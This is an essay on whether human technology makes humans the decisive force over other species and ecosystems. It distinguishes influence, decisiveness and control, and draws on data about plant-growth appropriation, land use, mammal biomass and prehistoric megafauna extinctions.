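# Whether Human Technology Makes Humans the Decisive Force over Other Species and Ecosystems

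## What it means to say that humans dominate other species

To say that humans dominate other species means that *Homo sapiens* now does more than any other species to determine which plants and animals live, where they live and in what numbers. Ecologists make this claim about land, water and air, historians apply it to farming and the extinctions that followed human migration, and philosophers discuss the moral position of a species with this much power. The usual explanation for human dominance is technology, including fire, ploughs, engines and gene-editing tools. Some writers infer that more capable machines could one day hold the same power over humans.

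Hardly anyone disputes that humans have changed the living world, but it is less clear what people mean when they call this change "dominance." They may mean that humans alter other species, that the fate of other species depends on what humans do, or that humans get the results they want. Writers often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

A standard scientific statement of the claim is *Human Domination of Earth's Ecosystems* (1997), in which Vitousek, Mooney and colleagues concluded that people live on a "human-dominated planet". They based this on how much people had changed the planet in total. People had transformed between a third and a half of the land surface, raised the carbon dioxide in the air by nearly 30 percent since the start of the Industrial Revolution, and driven as many as a quarter of all bird species to extinction over two thousand years. On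 land, people also converted at least as much inert nitrogen gas into forms that organisms can use as all natural sources combined.

These figures all measure how much humans have changed. By the end of the article, the ecologists make a different claim, that "we control much of Earth", and some of their own evidence counts against it. One of their measures of dominance is the share of major sea fisheries that fleets had fully exploited, overexploited or depleted. By 1995, 22 percent were overexploited or depleted. Fleets don't intend to run out of fish, so a depleted fishery is a sign that humans have a large effect on it but poor control over it. The ecologists also acknowledge that people are changing the Earth faster than they are coming to understand it.

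### Influence, decisiveness and control

*Influence* means causing a change in another species or an ecosystem, intentionally or not. To establish influence, a researcher must measure the change and trace it to people. For example, Vitousek and colleagues describe how the mix of carbon isotopes in the air and in tree rings shows that the extra carbon dioxide comes from fossil fuels and cleared land.

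*Decisiveness* is stronger than influence. Humans are decisive for a species when its fate would have been different had they acted differently, all else being equal. Nobody can measure that directly, because it requires a comparison with a history that did not happen. Suppose sailors hunt a flightless bird that lives only on a small island, and a volcano is about to bury the island. The sailors severely influence the birds, but they are not decisive for the species' survival, because it was going to vanish anyway. Milder cases of influence without decisiveness are probably very common. For example, extra carbon dioxide reaches every ecosystem on land and speeds the growth of most plants, but presumably many of those plants would survive or die out regardless.

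Whether humans are decisive depends on which alternative actions count. If "had humans acted differently" includes anything physically possible, even a deliberate campaign of destruction, then humans are decisive for almost every large animal alive, including those that nobody has ever disturbed. A narrower reading includes only what people might realistically have done, such as farming less land or banning a pesticide. This reading is more informative, though people can disagree about what was realistic.

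*Control* is the ability to reliably bring about an intended result in another species and to maintain it. A single lucky success does not qualify, nor does a result that fades while people are still working to maintain it. A result that lasts only as long as people keep working can qualify, as a regularly mowed lawn does. Evidence for control must come from a record of attempts that includes the failures. Being decisive does not imply having control, since a toddler alone in a laboratory can determine whether the glassware survives without being able to produce an intended result reliably.

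Cattle come close to satisfying all three definitions. Farmers choose which animals breed, what they eat and when they die, and they get roughly the milk and meat they planned for. The wild ancestor of cattle, the aurochs, is extinct, and the number of cattle alive next year depends almost entirely on human decisions. Humans have less control over whether cattle survive as a species. If farmers abandoned their herds, the population would crash, but cattle might well survive, since feral herds already live without farmers in several countries.

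Humans have been decisive for the brown rat's success but have had little control over where it lives. The species came from Asia and reached every continent except Antarctica, largely by ship, and it thrives on human grain, refuse and drains. Without trade and cities it would be far less widespread. Almost nobody wanted it to spread, and city governments have trapped and poisoned rats for generations without getting rid of them. Lasting eradications have mostly been on islands.

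Bacteria also live in rock a kilometre and more below ground, many of them on chemical energy from water and minerals. People have some influence on them at scattered mines, wells and boreholes, where drilling brings in fluids and microbes from the surface. Beyond those points, it is hard to name anything humans might plausibly do, or stop doing, that would alter the fate of these bacteria, and nobody has a way of managing them. Vitousek and colleagues were careful to claim only that no ecosystem "on Earth's surface" is free of pervasive human influence, which leaves out the deep rock.

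### Humans as gods

Popular versions of the claim tend to use religious language. Stewart Brand began the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and books first published in 1968, with the sentence "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." Later readers have taken this as a statement about the planet. UNLV's *Thing Makers, Tool Freaks and Prototypers*, for example, credits Brand with describing an age of human influence on the conditions for life decades before anyone had named it. The purpose statement of the *Whole Earth Catalog* (1970) has a narrower subject and does not mention other species. Brand goes on to complain there about the remote power of government, big business, formal education and the church, and contrasts it with the power of individuals to educate themselves and shape their own surroundings.

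Elkington (2009), in *Stewart Brand Was God*, noted that in Brand's newer, more urgent version of the motto, people "HAVE to get good at" being gods. In both versions, humans are decisive but not in control, because they still need to get good at the role.

According to the LitCharts study guide to *Sapiens*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes humans as one animal among many in a corner of Africa 70,000 years ago who now function almost like gods, creating new forms of life and ruling the world. SuperSummary's *Part 1 Summary* attributes to Harari the view that farming made humans gods over other species, with the observation that domestic dogs far outnumber wolves and chickens outnumber penguins. These counts show which animals have multiplied alongside humans, but they do not by themselves show that people got what they intended, since rats also outnumber rare wild rodents without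 people having wanted more rats.

Harari's claim about control concerns disease, famine and war. *The New Human Agenda*, the opening chapter of Harari's *Homo Deus*, says that these were once forces of nature but are now manageable challenges, and that people know what to do about them and usually succeed. In the case of disease, Harari argues that germs depend on chance mutations to get past human defences, whereas doctors accumulate knowledge and design treatments. This is at least the right sort of argument for control, because Harari names an intended result and a reliable means of reaching it, and the argument can be tested against the record of medicine. But it covers only the small group of microbes that make people ill, and it seems at odds with the afterword to *Sapiens*, where Harari concludes that humans do not know what they want.

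In *Dominion* (2024), the philosopher Hugh Desmond treats dominance as a fact that people cannot escape by being more moral. Desmond argues that in any relationship between humans and other animals, humans make the decisions and the animals are subject to them. Dogs, for example, do not plan to breed kinder humans. A mosquito or a rhinoceros can kill a person, but only people organise to make whole environments uninhabitable for a pest. Humans also make the decisions when they protect animals, as when ecologists decide how to protect orangutans and the orangutans have no say. Desmond therefore wants people to admit their power and use it as an adult does with a child, instead of pretending that they treat animals as equals.

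As far as anyone knows, only humans form long-range plans about other species, and control requires intentions. But having plans is poor evidence that they work. Desmond writes that humans can "turn our desires into reality" and mould other species, but the example is the dog, which is about as favourable a case as one could pick. The passage on pests shows only that people set out to exterminate them. Desmond also calls animal suffering a byproduct of the effort to improve human life, which makes it an example of influence that is often decisive but that nobody intends.

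Humans can have power over other species while depending on them for food, soil and air, although some people argue that this dependence means humans cannot be their masters. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, illustrates the point with the lord of the manor, who was still a lord even though he could not have survived a revolt by all his peasants at once. The comparison fits only in part, because a lord's power consisted largely in his peasants' obedience, and soil bacteria and wild bees do not obey humans.

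Do the Math, a blog critical of industrial civilisation, objects instead to the idea that humans are better than other species and therefore entitled to displace them. It treats this idea of human supremacy as a self-flattering belief that arose with farming, when people began to decide what should grow and what should not. The blog and Desmond mostly agree about what people do to wild populations, and someone could accept every causal claim about dominance while rejecting the entitlement.

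### Transforming a planet without aims

Desmond begins with a comparison that should caution against treating planetary change as mastery. Cyanobacteria are microbes that live on sunlight and give off oxygen as waste. Roughly two billion years ago (geologists often put the first lasting rise nearer 2.4 billion), this oxygen began to build up in an atmosphere that had held almost none, and it was poisonous to much of the life of the time. Desmond writes that a mass extinction followed and that the survivors had to adapt. The change in the atmosphere is not in doubt, but the extinction is partly an inference because microbes leave few fossils.

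By the measures that Vitousek and colleagues used, cyanobacteria changed the Earth more than humans have. By 1997, humans had increased carbon dioxide, a trace gas in the atmosphere, by nearly 30 percent by burning fuel and clearing land. Cyanobacteria, together with the algae and plants that inherited their chemistry, supplied practically all the free oxygen in the atmosphere, which is now about a fifth oxygen. Cyanobacteria were also decisive, since animals would not exist without them. But they did not control any of this, because bacteria have no goals and could not have noticed that the oxygen was poisonous and made less of it.

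Humans can sometimes notice and correct the damage they do. Chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that were harmless to breathe, turned out to destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Vitousek and colleagues count this damage among the great surprises of environmental science, and call the international response the best example then available of people dealing effectively with a global change. If humans differ from cyanobacteria in their power over the planet, it is because humans can notice and correct their effects, and the size of those effects is no evidence of that ability. Kolbert, in *Under a White Sky*, describes warming, acidifying oceans and rising seas as "by-products of our species's success", a phrase that could also describe the changes cyanobacteria caused.

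The debate over the Anthropocene is also about influence. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen popularised the word in 2000 as a name for a new geological epoch of human impact. In 2023 a working group proposed that the epoch begin in the mid-twentieth century, with plutonium from nuclear tests as its marker and the mud of Crawford Lake in Canada as its reference site. Stratigraphers, the geologists who divide the Earth's past by its layers, rejected the proposal in March 2024. According to IBB-CSIC (2024), twelve voted against, four voted in favour and two abstained, and approval needed 60 percent.

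Geologists whom Eos interviewed afterwards objected that eighty years is very short for an epoch, that one set of radioactive markers is a weak basis for defining it, and that the plants and animals of the present epoch, the Holocene, are still here. Supporters disputed the procedure, but the international geological bodies, IUGS and ICS, upheld the result in a statement that also kept "Anthropocene" as an "invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system". The vote was about a unit of the geological time scale, so neither outcome would have settled whether humans dominate other species. Plutonium in lake mud is excellent evidence that humans have left a trace everywhere, but it does not show that they can get what they want from any species.

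### Which species, since when, and which humans

Claims about "other species" are often about large animals, and evidence about elephants or cod may be sound without applying to fungi. Desmond calls humans unique in numbers, range and ecological dominance "compared with other large-bodied animals", but grants that water bears and Argentine ants also live across the globe. Practical Ethics compares the human population with that of large wild mammals. Vitousek and colleagues point out that most species on Earth have not yet been identified, so a claim about all of them goes well beyond what anyone has counted.

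Accounts of human dominance differ on when it began as much as on which species it covers. SuperSummary reports Harari's view that humans became gods over other species with farming, but in *Industrial farming is one of the worst crimes in history* Harari dates the first significant human impact on an ecosystem to about 45,000 years ago, when people arrived in Australia and most of its large animals disappeared. Desmond starts about two million years ago in East Africa, with marginal predators whose cleverness was no great advantage over speed or claws, and dates domestication to about 10,000 years ago and engines to about 250 years ago. The choice of date limits the possible explanations. If hunters with stone tools could already wipe out most of a continent's large animals (how much the climate contributed is still disputed), then people did not need ploughs or engines to be decisive for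 other species, though they may have needed them to control those species.

"Humans" is ambiguous as well. *The New Human Agenda* opens by describing humanity as a single person who wakes up and checks the diary for the day's business. But the same chapter holds that famines today are political and happen because some politician wants them. If some people starve others on purpose, that is a reason to doubt that humanity acts as a single person.

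The ambiguity of "humans" matters little for claims about influence. Billions of people can warm the atmosphere without coordinating, and the warming is the same as if they had planned it. It is harder to say who is decisive. No single farmer who clears a field decides whether a forest bird species survives, though all the farmers together may, and "had humans acted differently" could mean one landowner, one ministry or everyone. Desmond notes that people differ widely over the treatment of animals, with a growing minority avoiding meat while most still eat it.

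Control is the hardest sense of dominance to apply to humans as a whole, because it requires an intended result and people intend opposite things. If conservationists want wolves back and shepherds want them gone, some people will be satisfied whatever happens to the wolves. Humans then control wolves by default if satisfying some people is enough, but not if control requires a goal shared by humanity as a whole, which never wanted any particular number of wolves. The claim becomes testable when it is about a specific group, such as whether a given government can keep the number of wolves within its borders at the level it has chosen.

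## How much land, plant growth and animal mass humans have taken over

Nearly every land animal depends on the year's plant growth, either by eating plants or by eating other animals that depend on them. When people use more of that growth, less remains for other species, so ecologists often use the human share as a single measure of human influence. Haberl, Erb and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation of net primary production*, called this share a prominent measure of "the human domination of the biosphere". Other researchers map the land that people use, or estimate the total weight of people, livestock and wild animals.

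### The human share of plant growth

Ecologists call the plant matter that grows in a year, after the plants' own respiration, *net primary production*. The human share of it is *human appropriation of net primary production*, or HANPP. To calculate it, researchers first estimate potential growth, which is what plants would produce in today's climate if nobody used the land. They then estimate how much actually grows. The difference is the growth that people have lost, or sometimes gained, by converting land to fields, pastures and towns. Finally, they add whatever people and livestock harvest, including roots and stalks that die in the process:

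HANPP = (potential growth − actual growth) + harvest

Suppose a hectare of forest would grow 10 tonnes of plant matter a year. A farmer clears it for maize, which grows 8 tonnes, and harvests 6. The farmer has appropriated 8 tonnes, counting the 2 that no longer grow and the 6 harvested. That leaves 2 tonnes for insects, birds and life in the soil.

*A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) puts the world's potential plant growth in 2020 at 62,348 million tonnes of carbon. Land conversion had reduced this by 1,385 million tonnes, and people and livestock harvested another 10,342 million. Together these took 11,727 million tonnes, or 19 percent of potential growth, and left about 50,600 million tonnes for everything else.

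| Land in 2020 | Area (million km²) | Potential growth | Lost through conversion | Harvest | HANPP | Share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 15.7 | 8,646 | −858 | 6,776 | 5,918 | 68% |
| Grazing land | 47.1 | 23,060 | 1,655 | 1,783 | 3,439 | 15% |
| Forestry | 19.9 | 14,510 | 0 | 1,636 | 1,636 | 11% |
| Built-up land | 1.6 | 881 | 588 | 147 | 734 | 83% |
| Wilderness | 47.3 | 15,251 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
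| All land | 131.6 | 62,348 | 1,385 | 10,342 | 11,727 | 19% |

All figures come from Matej and colleagues, and growth and harvest are in millions of tonnes of carbon a year. The wilderness row is the total minus the other rows. The published table lists 20 percent for built-up land, but the tonnages in the same table work out to 83 percent.

HANPP averages 19 percent of potential plant growth, but it varies widely by land use and region. Cropland covers about an eighth of the land but accounts for half of all HANPP, and farmers leave less than a third of its potential growth to other species. In managed forests, HANPP is only 11 percent of potential growth, partly because Matej and colleagues assume that these forests grow as fast as wild ones would. Regionally, it ranges from 13 percent in Russia and Central Asia to 36 percent in Europe.

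HANPP comes closer than most measures to capturing how decisive humans are, because it compares the real world with one in which nobody used the land. Researchers estimate plant growth in that unused world with a computer model of vegetation, which they can check only in places that people have left alone. Most such models put potential growth at about 60,000 million tonnes, but one gives 78,200 million. Even an exact figure would be little help in judging the fate of any particular species, because a world average hides differences between habitats. Farming may have destroyed nearly all the habitat of a bird that nests only on fertile lowland plains without affecting a bird of the high tundra.

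Estimates of how much plant growth humans take can depend more on what is counted than on the model used. In 1986, Vitousek and three colleagues published one of the first such estimates, using three definitions. People took about 3 percent of plant growth on land counting only the food, feed and wood that they and their livestock used directly, about 31 percent counting everything that grew on land devoted to human purposes, and about 40 percent when growth lost through land conversion was added. Later writers tend to cite only one figure. *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* (2010) gives 40 percent, while *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* (2023) attributes an estimate of about 33 percent to Vitousek and colleagues.

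### Why fields now outgrow the vegetation they replaced

Land conversion has reduced plant growth on grazing land and in towns but increased it on cropland. In 2020, plant growth on the world's cropland contained 858 million tonnes more carbon, or 10 percent more, than wild vegetation would have produced on the same land. Fields often lie bare for part of the year, while a forest or prairie can use the whole growing season, but farmers more than make up the difference by supplying what plants are short of, mainly nitrogen and water.

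Plants need nitrogen to build proteins. Nearly four-fifths of the air is nitrogen, but its atoms are bound in pairs too tightly for plants to use. In the wild, plants depend mostly on certain microbes to break that bond. Since the early twentieth century, factories have also done this through the Haber–Bosch process, which uses heat and high pressure to combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas. This makes ammonia, the basis of nearly all synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. According to *Ecological science and tomorrow's world*, Haber–Bosch supplied 55 percent of the nitrogen converted from the air into usable forms in 2007. Estimates that include ocean microbes give it a smaller but still large share.

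Water limits growth because plants take in carbon dioxide through pores in their leaves and lose water through the same pores. In dry weather they close the pores, and growth slows or stops. Irrigation lets a crop keep them open. In warm countries, it also lets farmers grow a second or third crop in months when the land would otherwise be dry.

Asia has the largest gain. In 2020, its cropland grew 1,224 million tonnes more than the 2,815 million it would have grown without farming, an increase of 43 percent. The harvest alone, at 3,009 million tonnes, exceeded that natural growth. African farmers use much less fertiliser and irrigation, and their cropland grew 517 million tonnes less than it would have naturally. Matej and colleagues treat growth above the natural level as a general sign of heavy irrigation, fertiliser or pesticide use, all of which tend to harm other species on and around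 the field.

The extra growth also takes energy. *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* reports that hunter-gatherers spent about a tenth of a calorie to obtain one calorie of food. By around 1900 the energy spent had risen to about one calorie, and it is now ten or more, mostly from fossil fuels. The modern figure is for food on the table, so it presumably includes processing and transport as well as farming.

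Fertiliser can raise a harvest while lowering HANPP. If the farmer with the maize field spreads fertiliser, the field might grow 12 tonnes, of which the farmer harvests 9. The harvest rises by half, but 3 tonnes remain for other species instead of 2, so HANPP falls from 8 tonnes to 7. Something similar has happened on a large scale. *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013) found that HANPP doubled while the human population nearly quadrupled, so HANPP per person fell by almost half. BOKU, the Vienna university where much of this work takes place, summarised a later study of the years 1910 to 2010 in *Read about spatial patterns of global land-use intensification in the 20th century* (2021). The study found that more intensive land use was the most important driver of HANPP worldwide, and increasingly so over time.

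The total plant growth from which people take their share has probably increased too. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites estimates that global plant growth has risen by as much as 20 percent in fifty years. According to Reducing Suffering, a personal website, a graph by Krausmann and colleagues shows that land plants grew slightly more in 2005, even with that year's fields and cities, than they would have grown in 1910 with no land use. Extra carbon dioxide is the likely reason. More growth does not necessarily help wild species, because much of it is now in single-crop fields and plantations, where few other species can live.

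### How much land people have transformed

Estimates of how much land people have transformed range from about a third to 95 percent. The range comes mostly from differences in what is counted as transformed, with very little disagreement about what is on the ground. In the table above, cropland and built-up land together cover 13 percent of the total. Adding managed forest raises the figure to 28 percent, and adding grazing land raises it to 64 percent.

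Grazing makes the biggest difference to estimates of land use, and it is the hardest use to define. Matej and colleagues classified each square kilometre by placing towns first, then crops, then unproductive land and wilderness, then the pastures that governments report, then dense forest. They classed whatever remained as grazing land because animals might graze there. This includes open woodland, where trees cover 15 to 40 percent of the ground. A savannah that a few goats cross each spring can therefore count as used land along with a fertilised dairy pasture, although their detailed maps separate open woodland from treeless pasture. However, they class some other lightly used land as wilderness, including places where people sometimes gather firewood, mushrooms or wild honey.

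*Managing the middle* (Kennedy, Oakleaf and colleagues, 2019) mapped 13 kinds of human pressure, including crops, livestock, roads, mines and power lines, and found at least some sign of modification on about 95 percent of land outside Antarctica. But a place counts as modified if it has even a single road or sparse livestock, and the study rated just over half of the world's ecological regions as only moderately modified.

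Researchers also calculate these percentages from different totals. *Circling the drain* (2022) reports that people have altered 70 percent of the land that plants could occupy, which excludes ice and the barest deserts. Matej and colleagues write that people have made considerable use of more than two-thirds of the ice-free land surface for over a century. *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* gives 40 percent of all land, within the range Vitousek and colleagues reported in 1997.

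The high figure is the right one for human influence in the broadest sense, because a road does change the land. But the claim that humans have replaced what used to live somewhere fits the 13 percent of land under crops and buildings much better than it fits a savannah grazed by goats. On that 13 percent, humans are also plainly decisive for most wild plants, which would grow there if people did not farm or build on it.

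### Whether industry was the turning point

Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues (2021) argue in *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* that humans took over the land long before the industrial age brought fertiliser factories and tractors. They used a reconstruction of past populations and land use to map where people lived from 10,000 BCE onwards. They estimate that people already inhabited nearly three-quarters of the Earth's land in 10,000 BCE, including more than 90 percent of tropical woodland. By their estimate, uninhabited land has since shrunk only from a little over a quarter of the total to roughly a fifth.

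If this is right, most places that conservationists call wild or untouched have a long history of burning, hunting and planting. Ellis and colleagues conclude that the present loss of species comes mainly from newcomers taking over land that earlier societies had used for thousands of years without ruining it, and using it much more intensively. They think the loss seldom comes from people entering empty land.

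The maps show where people lived rather than what they changed. Ellis and colleagues treat inhabited land as land that people shaped, because archaeologists have found that societies of the time burned vegetation, hunted and moved useful plants. But the effect per square kilometre must often have been slight. *Circling the drain* puts the human population 11,000 years ago at about 4 million, which works out at about one person per 25 square kilometres of inhabited land. Fire can spread a long way from a small camp, and hunting can remove animals that shape a whole landscape, so a few people might still have changed some places a great deal, but it seems unlikely that they did so everywhere.

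Ellis and colleagues also report that, in landscapes now classed as natural, the number of vertebrate species is more closely correlated with past land use than with present land use. Earlier societies may have helped sustain the variety of species. Alternatively, people may have settled where food was plentiful, and many other species may have lived there for the same reason.

The evidence for industry as a turning point is the increase in how much land and plant growth people used. *Contrasting influences of biogeophysical and biogeochemical impacts of historical land use* (2022) reports that cropland expanded by 173 percent and grazing land by 177 percent between 1850 and 2014. Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) doubled during the twentieth century. These figures are compatible with the maps of early settlement, because people reached most of the land long before the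 amount they took from it rose steeply.

Farming had a large effect on vegetation that HANPP barely reflects. *Circling the drain* reports that the total mass of land plants has fallen by about half since farming began some 11,000 years ago, yet figures from Matej and colleagues put yearly growth before harvest only about 2 percent below its potential. Clearing forest for farmland can reduce plant mass far more than yearly growth, because a forest stores decades of growth as wood, while a wheat field that grows just as much in a year is cut to stubble at harvest.

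### The weight of people, livestock and wild mammals

Much of the extra plant growth on farmland feeds people and livestock. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals combined. Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues (2025), in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, estimate that people and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half.

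Other accounts of the same study make the decline sound steeper. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), a press release from the Weizmann Institute of Science, reports that the total mass of wild mammals fell by about 70 percent, from 200 to 60 million tonnes. The statements are compatible, but the more cautious one is probably wiser because people recorded so little about wild animals in 1850. Separate figures for sea and land suggest a fall of about two-thirds, from 180 to 60 million tonnes. Marine mammals fell from about 130 to 40 million tonnes, mainly because of industrial whaling, and Daily Maverick (2025) reports a fall from about 50 to 20 million tonnes on land.

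Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) reports that humans now make up 36 percent of the mass of all mammals, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent. Cattle alone account for 38 percent of the total. The world's dogs, including strays, weigh about as much as all wild land mammals, and farmed pigs weigh as much as all whales, seals and other marine mammals.

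The numbers for people and livestock come from censuses and farm statistics, so they should be fairly good, although *Circling the drain* repeats a series in which domesticated animals weigh about twice as much. The total mass of wild mammals is much harder to estimate. Researchers have worldwide population reports for only about 6 percent of land mammal species and use a statistical model to estimate the rest. That 6 percent includes most of the heavy animals, which makes the estimate more reliable but also makes the total depend on a few species. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science, African elephants in 1850 weighed roughly as much as all wild land mammals do now. If so, they made up about two-fifths of the land total in 1850, and an error in the elephant figure would shift the whole estimate.

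The method may also understate the decline, because the researchers assumed that the total weight of land species without historical records had not changed since 1850 (Nautilus, 2025). Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025), a release from the journals' publisher, advises caution about all the nineteenth-century estimates.

A study of one region gives some support to the claim that wild mammals on land have declined steeply. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* (2025) compares the medium-sized and large mammals now living at 73 sites in the dry forest of north-eastern Brazil with those expected there from a model of their natural ranges. The combined body weight of the species at a site, counting each species once, averages 390 kilograms in the modelled community and 90 kilograms in the present one, or 77 percent less.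 Large species had disappeared most often, and the sites that had kept the most were in protected areas. Because the method ignores the number of animals in each species, it cannot show how much the surviving populations have shrunk.

Poultry also outweigh wild birds on every estimate that Our World in Data considers, but the wild share of total bird mass could be from 14 to 44 percent, depending on how researchers count wild birds.

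*Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025), a study from the laboratory that weighed the mammals, compares how much animals move by multiplying each species' total mass by the distance it travels in a year. The human total was about 40 times that of all wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. Ron Milo, who heads the laboratory, said that the measure reveals "the true balance of power on Earth". That seems overstated, because about 65 percent of human movement is by car or motorcycle, so the measure mostly reflects how many people drive and how far. Traffic affects animals through roads, noise and exhaust, but driving is not in itself an exercise of power over other species.

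### How many large animals there used to be

The comparison with 1850 starts long after people had reached every continent except Antarctica. Comparisons with earlier periods depend on how many large animals were alive then, and researchers' estimates differ by a factor of three or more. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) used a 2008 estimate by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky and concluded that the total mass of large land mammals, including people and livestock, is now more than four times what it was before the great extinctions of the last ice age.

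Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, consider that starting point far too low. They read Barnosky's figure as 200 million tonnes and calculate about 700 million themselves. They assign 10 tonnes of plant-eating mammals per square kilometre to the 62 million square kilometres of land that grazing animals and fire could have kept open, and 1 tonne per square kilometre to another 71 million square kilometres of rainforest and drier country. They base the 10 tonnes on places with good records, such as the Serengeti today (11.6 tonnes) and the American plains when bison still filled them (10.3 tonnes). They support their total with a separate study, based on traces of methane in polar ice, that suggests about 800 million tonnes.

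The estimate is weakest where it extrapolates from a few well-stocked places to nearly half of the world's land. Productive African reserves average only 6.8 to 7.8 tonnes per square kilometre, and using a figure in that range lowers the total to a little over 500 million tonnes. Manzano and colleagues reply that farms now surround many reserves and block the migrations that once supported larger herds, which is plausible but hard to test. Sources also disagree on what the older study found, since Our World in Data cites it for only 120 million tonnes of land mammals 100,000 years ago.

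If Manzano and colleagues are right, livestock weigh only somewhat more than the wild herds that came before them, and farmers have mostly replaced wild animals rather than adding to the total. They use their high estimate of past herds to defend grazing livestock, but it also implies a larger loss of wild mammals. A fall from 700 million tonnes to today's 20 million is a loss of 97 percent, compared with about 83 percent from a start of 120 million. Climate may account for part of either loss.

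### Humans in the whole biosphere

All of these comparisons leave out most of life. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, including about 450 billion in plants, 70 billion in bacteria and 2 billion in all animals together. Arthropods, including marine crustaceans, make up around half of the animal total and contain about 17 times as much carbon as humans. Humans contain roughly 0.06 billion tonnes, or one nine-thousandth of the carbon in all living things. Greenpeace puts the combined share of plants, fungi and microbes at 99.6 percent. The estimate for bacteria is very rough, but no plausible correction would make humans a large part of the total.

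A species' total mass is a poor guide to its influence on other life. Humans together weigh about 1/7,500 as much as the world's plants, yet they appear to have halved the mass of plants on land.

The count of the whole biosphere is useful mainly for showing which species the evidence covers. Most bacterial mass lies deep underground and beneath the sea floor, where humans have little influence. Humans and their animals make up 95 percent of mammal mass, so mammals are close to the most favourable group for showing human dominance. Nobody has a comparable history for the world's insects or soil fungi.

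### Why a large share is not the same as control

HANPP counts both the plant growth people harvest and the growth lost through their use of the land, whether or not they intended the loss. On grazing land, 1,783 million tonnes are harvested and 1,655 million are lost. Part of the loss comes from replacing forest with pasture, which herders generally intended, and part comes from soil degradation, which they did not. If the soil gets worse and the animals eat the same amount, HANPP rises.

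HANPP can also fall as farmers get better at growing food. In 2020, African farmers took about 250 tonnes of carbon from each square kilometre of cropland, while Asian farmers took more than 600. Yet HANPP was 72 percent of potential growth on African cropland and 63 percent on Asian cropland. Ranking the two continents by HANPP would therefore wrongly place Africa above Asia in human control over plants.

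Animal mass totals also combine successes and failures. The 59 percent for livestock and pets includes dairy cows, which are roughly as numerous as farmers want, and also a great many stray dogs, whose numbers many city governments have tried and failed to reduce. Neither whalers nor fishing fleets set out to deplete the animals they catch. None of these totals shows what people intended or how often they failed to achieve it.

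The 43 percent of extra growth in Asia is probably the best evidence of control among these figures, because farmers there set out to grow more, used methods they expected to work, and have kept yields high for decades. But it shows control over only a few dozen crop species, and only while farmers keep supplying fertiliser and water. The weeds, insects and soil microbes in the same fields also respond to the extra nitrogen and water, and farmers have much less control over how they do.

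## Human power over whether a species survives

Extinction is a good test of whether humans are the decisive force. A species either survives or it does not, so the main question is whether it would have survived had people acted differently. The earliest cases are the hardest to settle, but they are important for explaining human power because the people involved had no farms, metal tools or engines.

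### The large animals lost in the last 50,000 years

Of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000. The extinct species included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, reviewed the debate about the cause and concluded that it was mainly hunting. Few small mammals, plants or sea animals died out in the same period. The losses also came at very different times. They occurred mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia and New Guinea, from about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, about 1,000 years ago in Madagascar, and only 600 years ago in New Zealand, which lost its giant flightless birds.

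Climate has trouble explaining this pattern. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through many swings of climate as severe as the last one, and disappeared from both only around the end of the last ice age. The losses fit the spread of humans much better. They were mildest in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived alongside human ancestors for a very long time, and worst where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, tested this country by country for all mammals of 10 kilograms or more and found the same link. (Svenning worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.)

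A fungus that grows on dung helps to date the declines of large plant-eaters. Its spores pass through the animals' guts and end up in lake mud, so a drop in spores suggests a drop in animals. In parts of North America, the spores became scarce about 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the sharp cold spell that some researchers blame for the declines. In Australia, they became scarce about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly steady.

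Small bands of hunters could have driven large animals extinct because large animals breed slowly. Suppose a population of 100,000 mammoths would grow by 5 percent a year without hunting, but hunters kill 6 percent a year. The population then shrinks by about 1 percent a year. About 74,000 mammoths are left after thirty years, a decline that a hunter might not notice, and none are left after about 1,150 years. The hunters have to keep killing the same share as mammoths become rare, which they could do if they also lived on more common prey. Rabbits breed fast enough to replace far heavier losses, which would explain why small species mostly survived.

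Recent studies of diet suggest people did hunt the largest animals. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere* describes a July 2026 study of 50 archaeological sites, which estimated that mammoths, ground sloths and similar giants supplied 83 to 88 percent of early Americans' food. The researchers compared the bones at campsites with the animals likely to have lived nearby, and found far more giants among the bones than their rarity in the wild would predict. The giants disappeared from north to south, by about 13,300 years ago in Alaska, 12,800 in the rest of North America and 11,600 in South America.

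Chemical evidence from bone gives a lower figure. *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet* (2024) reports measurements on the remains of an 18-month-old child, the only known skeleton from the Clovis culture of early North America. The researchers used these measurements to infer what the child's mother ate. Science News' *Dietary evidence bolsters Clovis hunters’ reputation as mammoth killers* puts mammoth at 35 to 40 percent of her diet and small mammals at 4 percent. The mammoth share is large, but the estimate is for only one woman.

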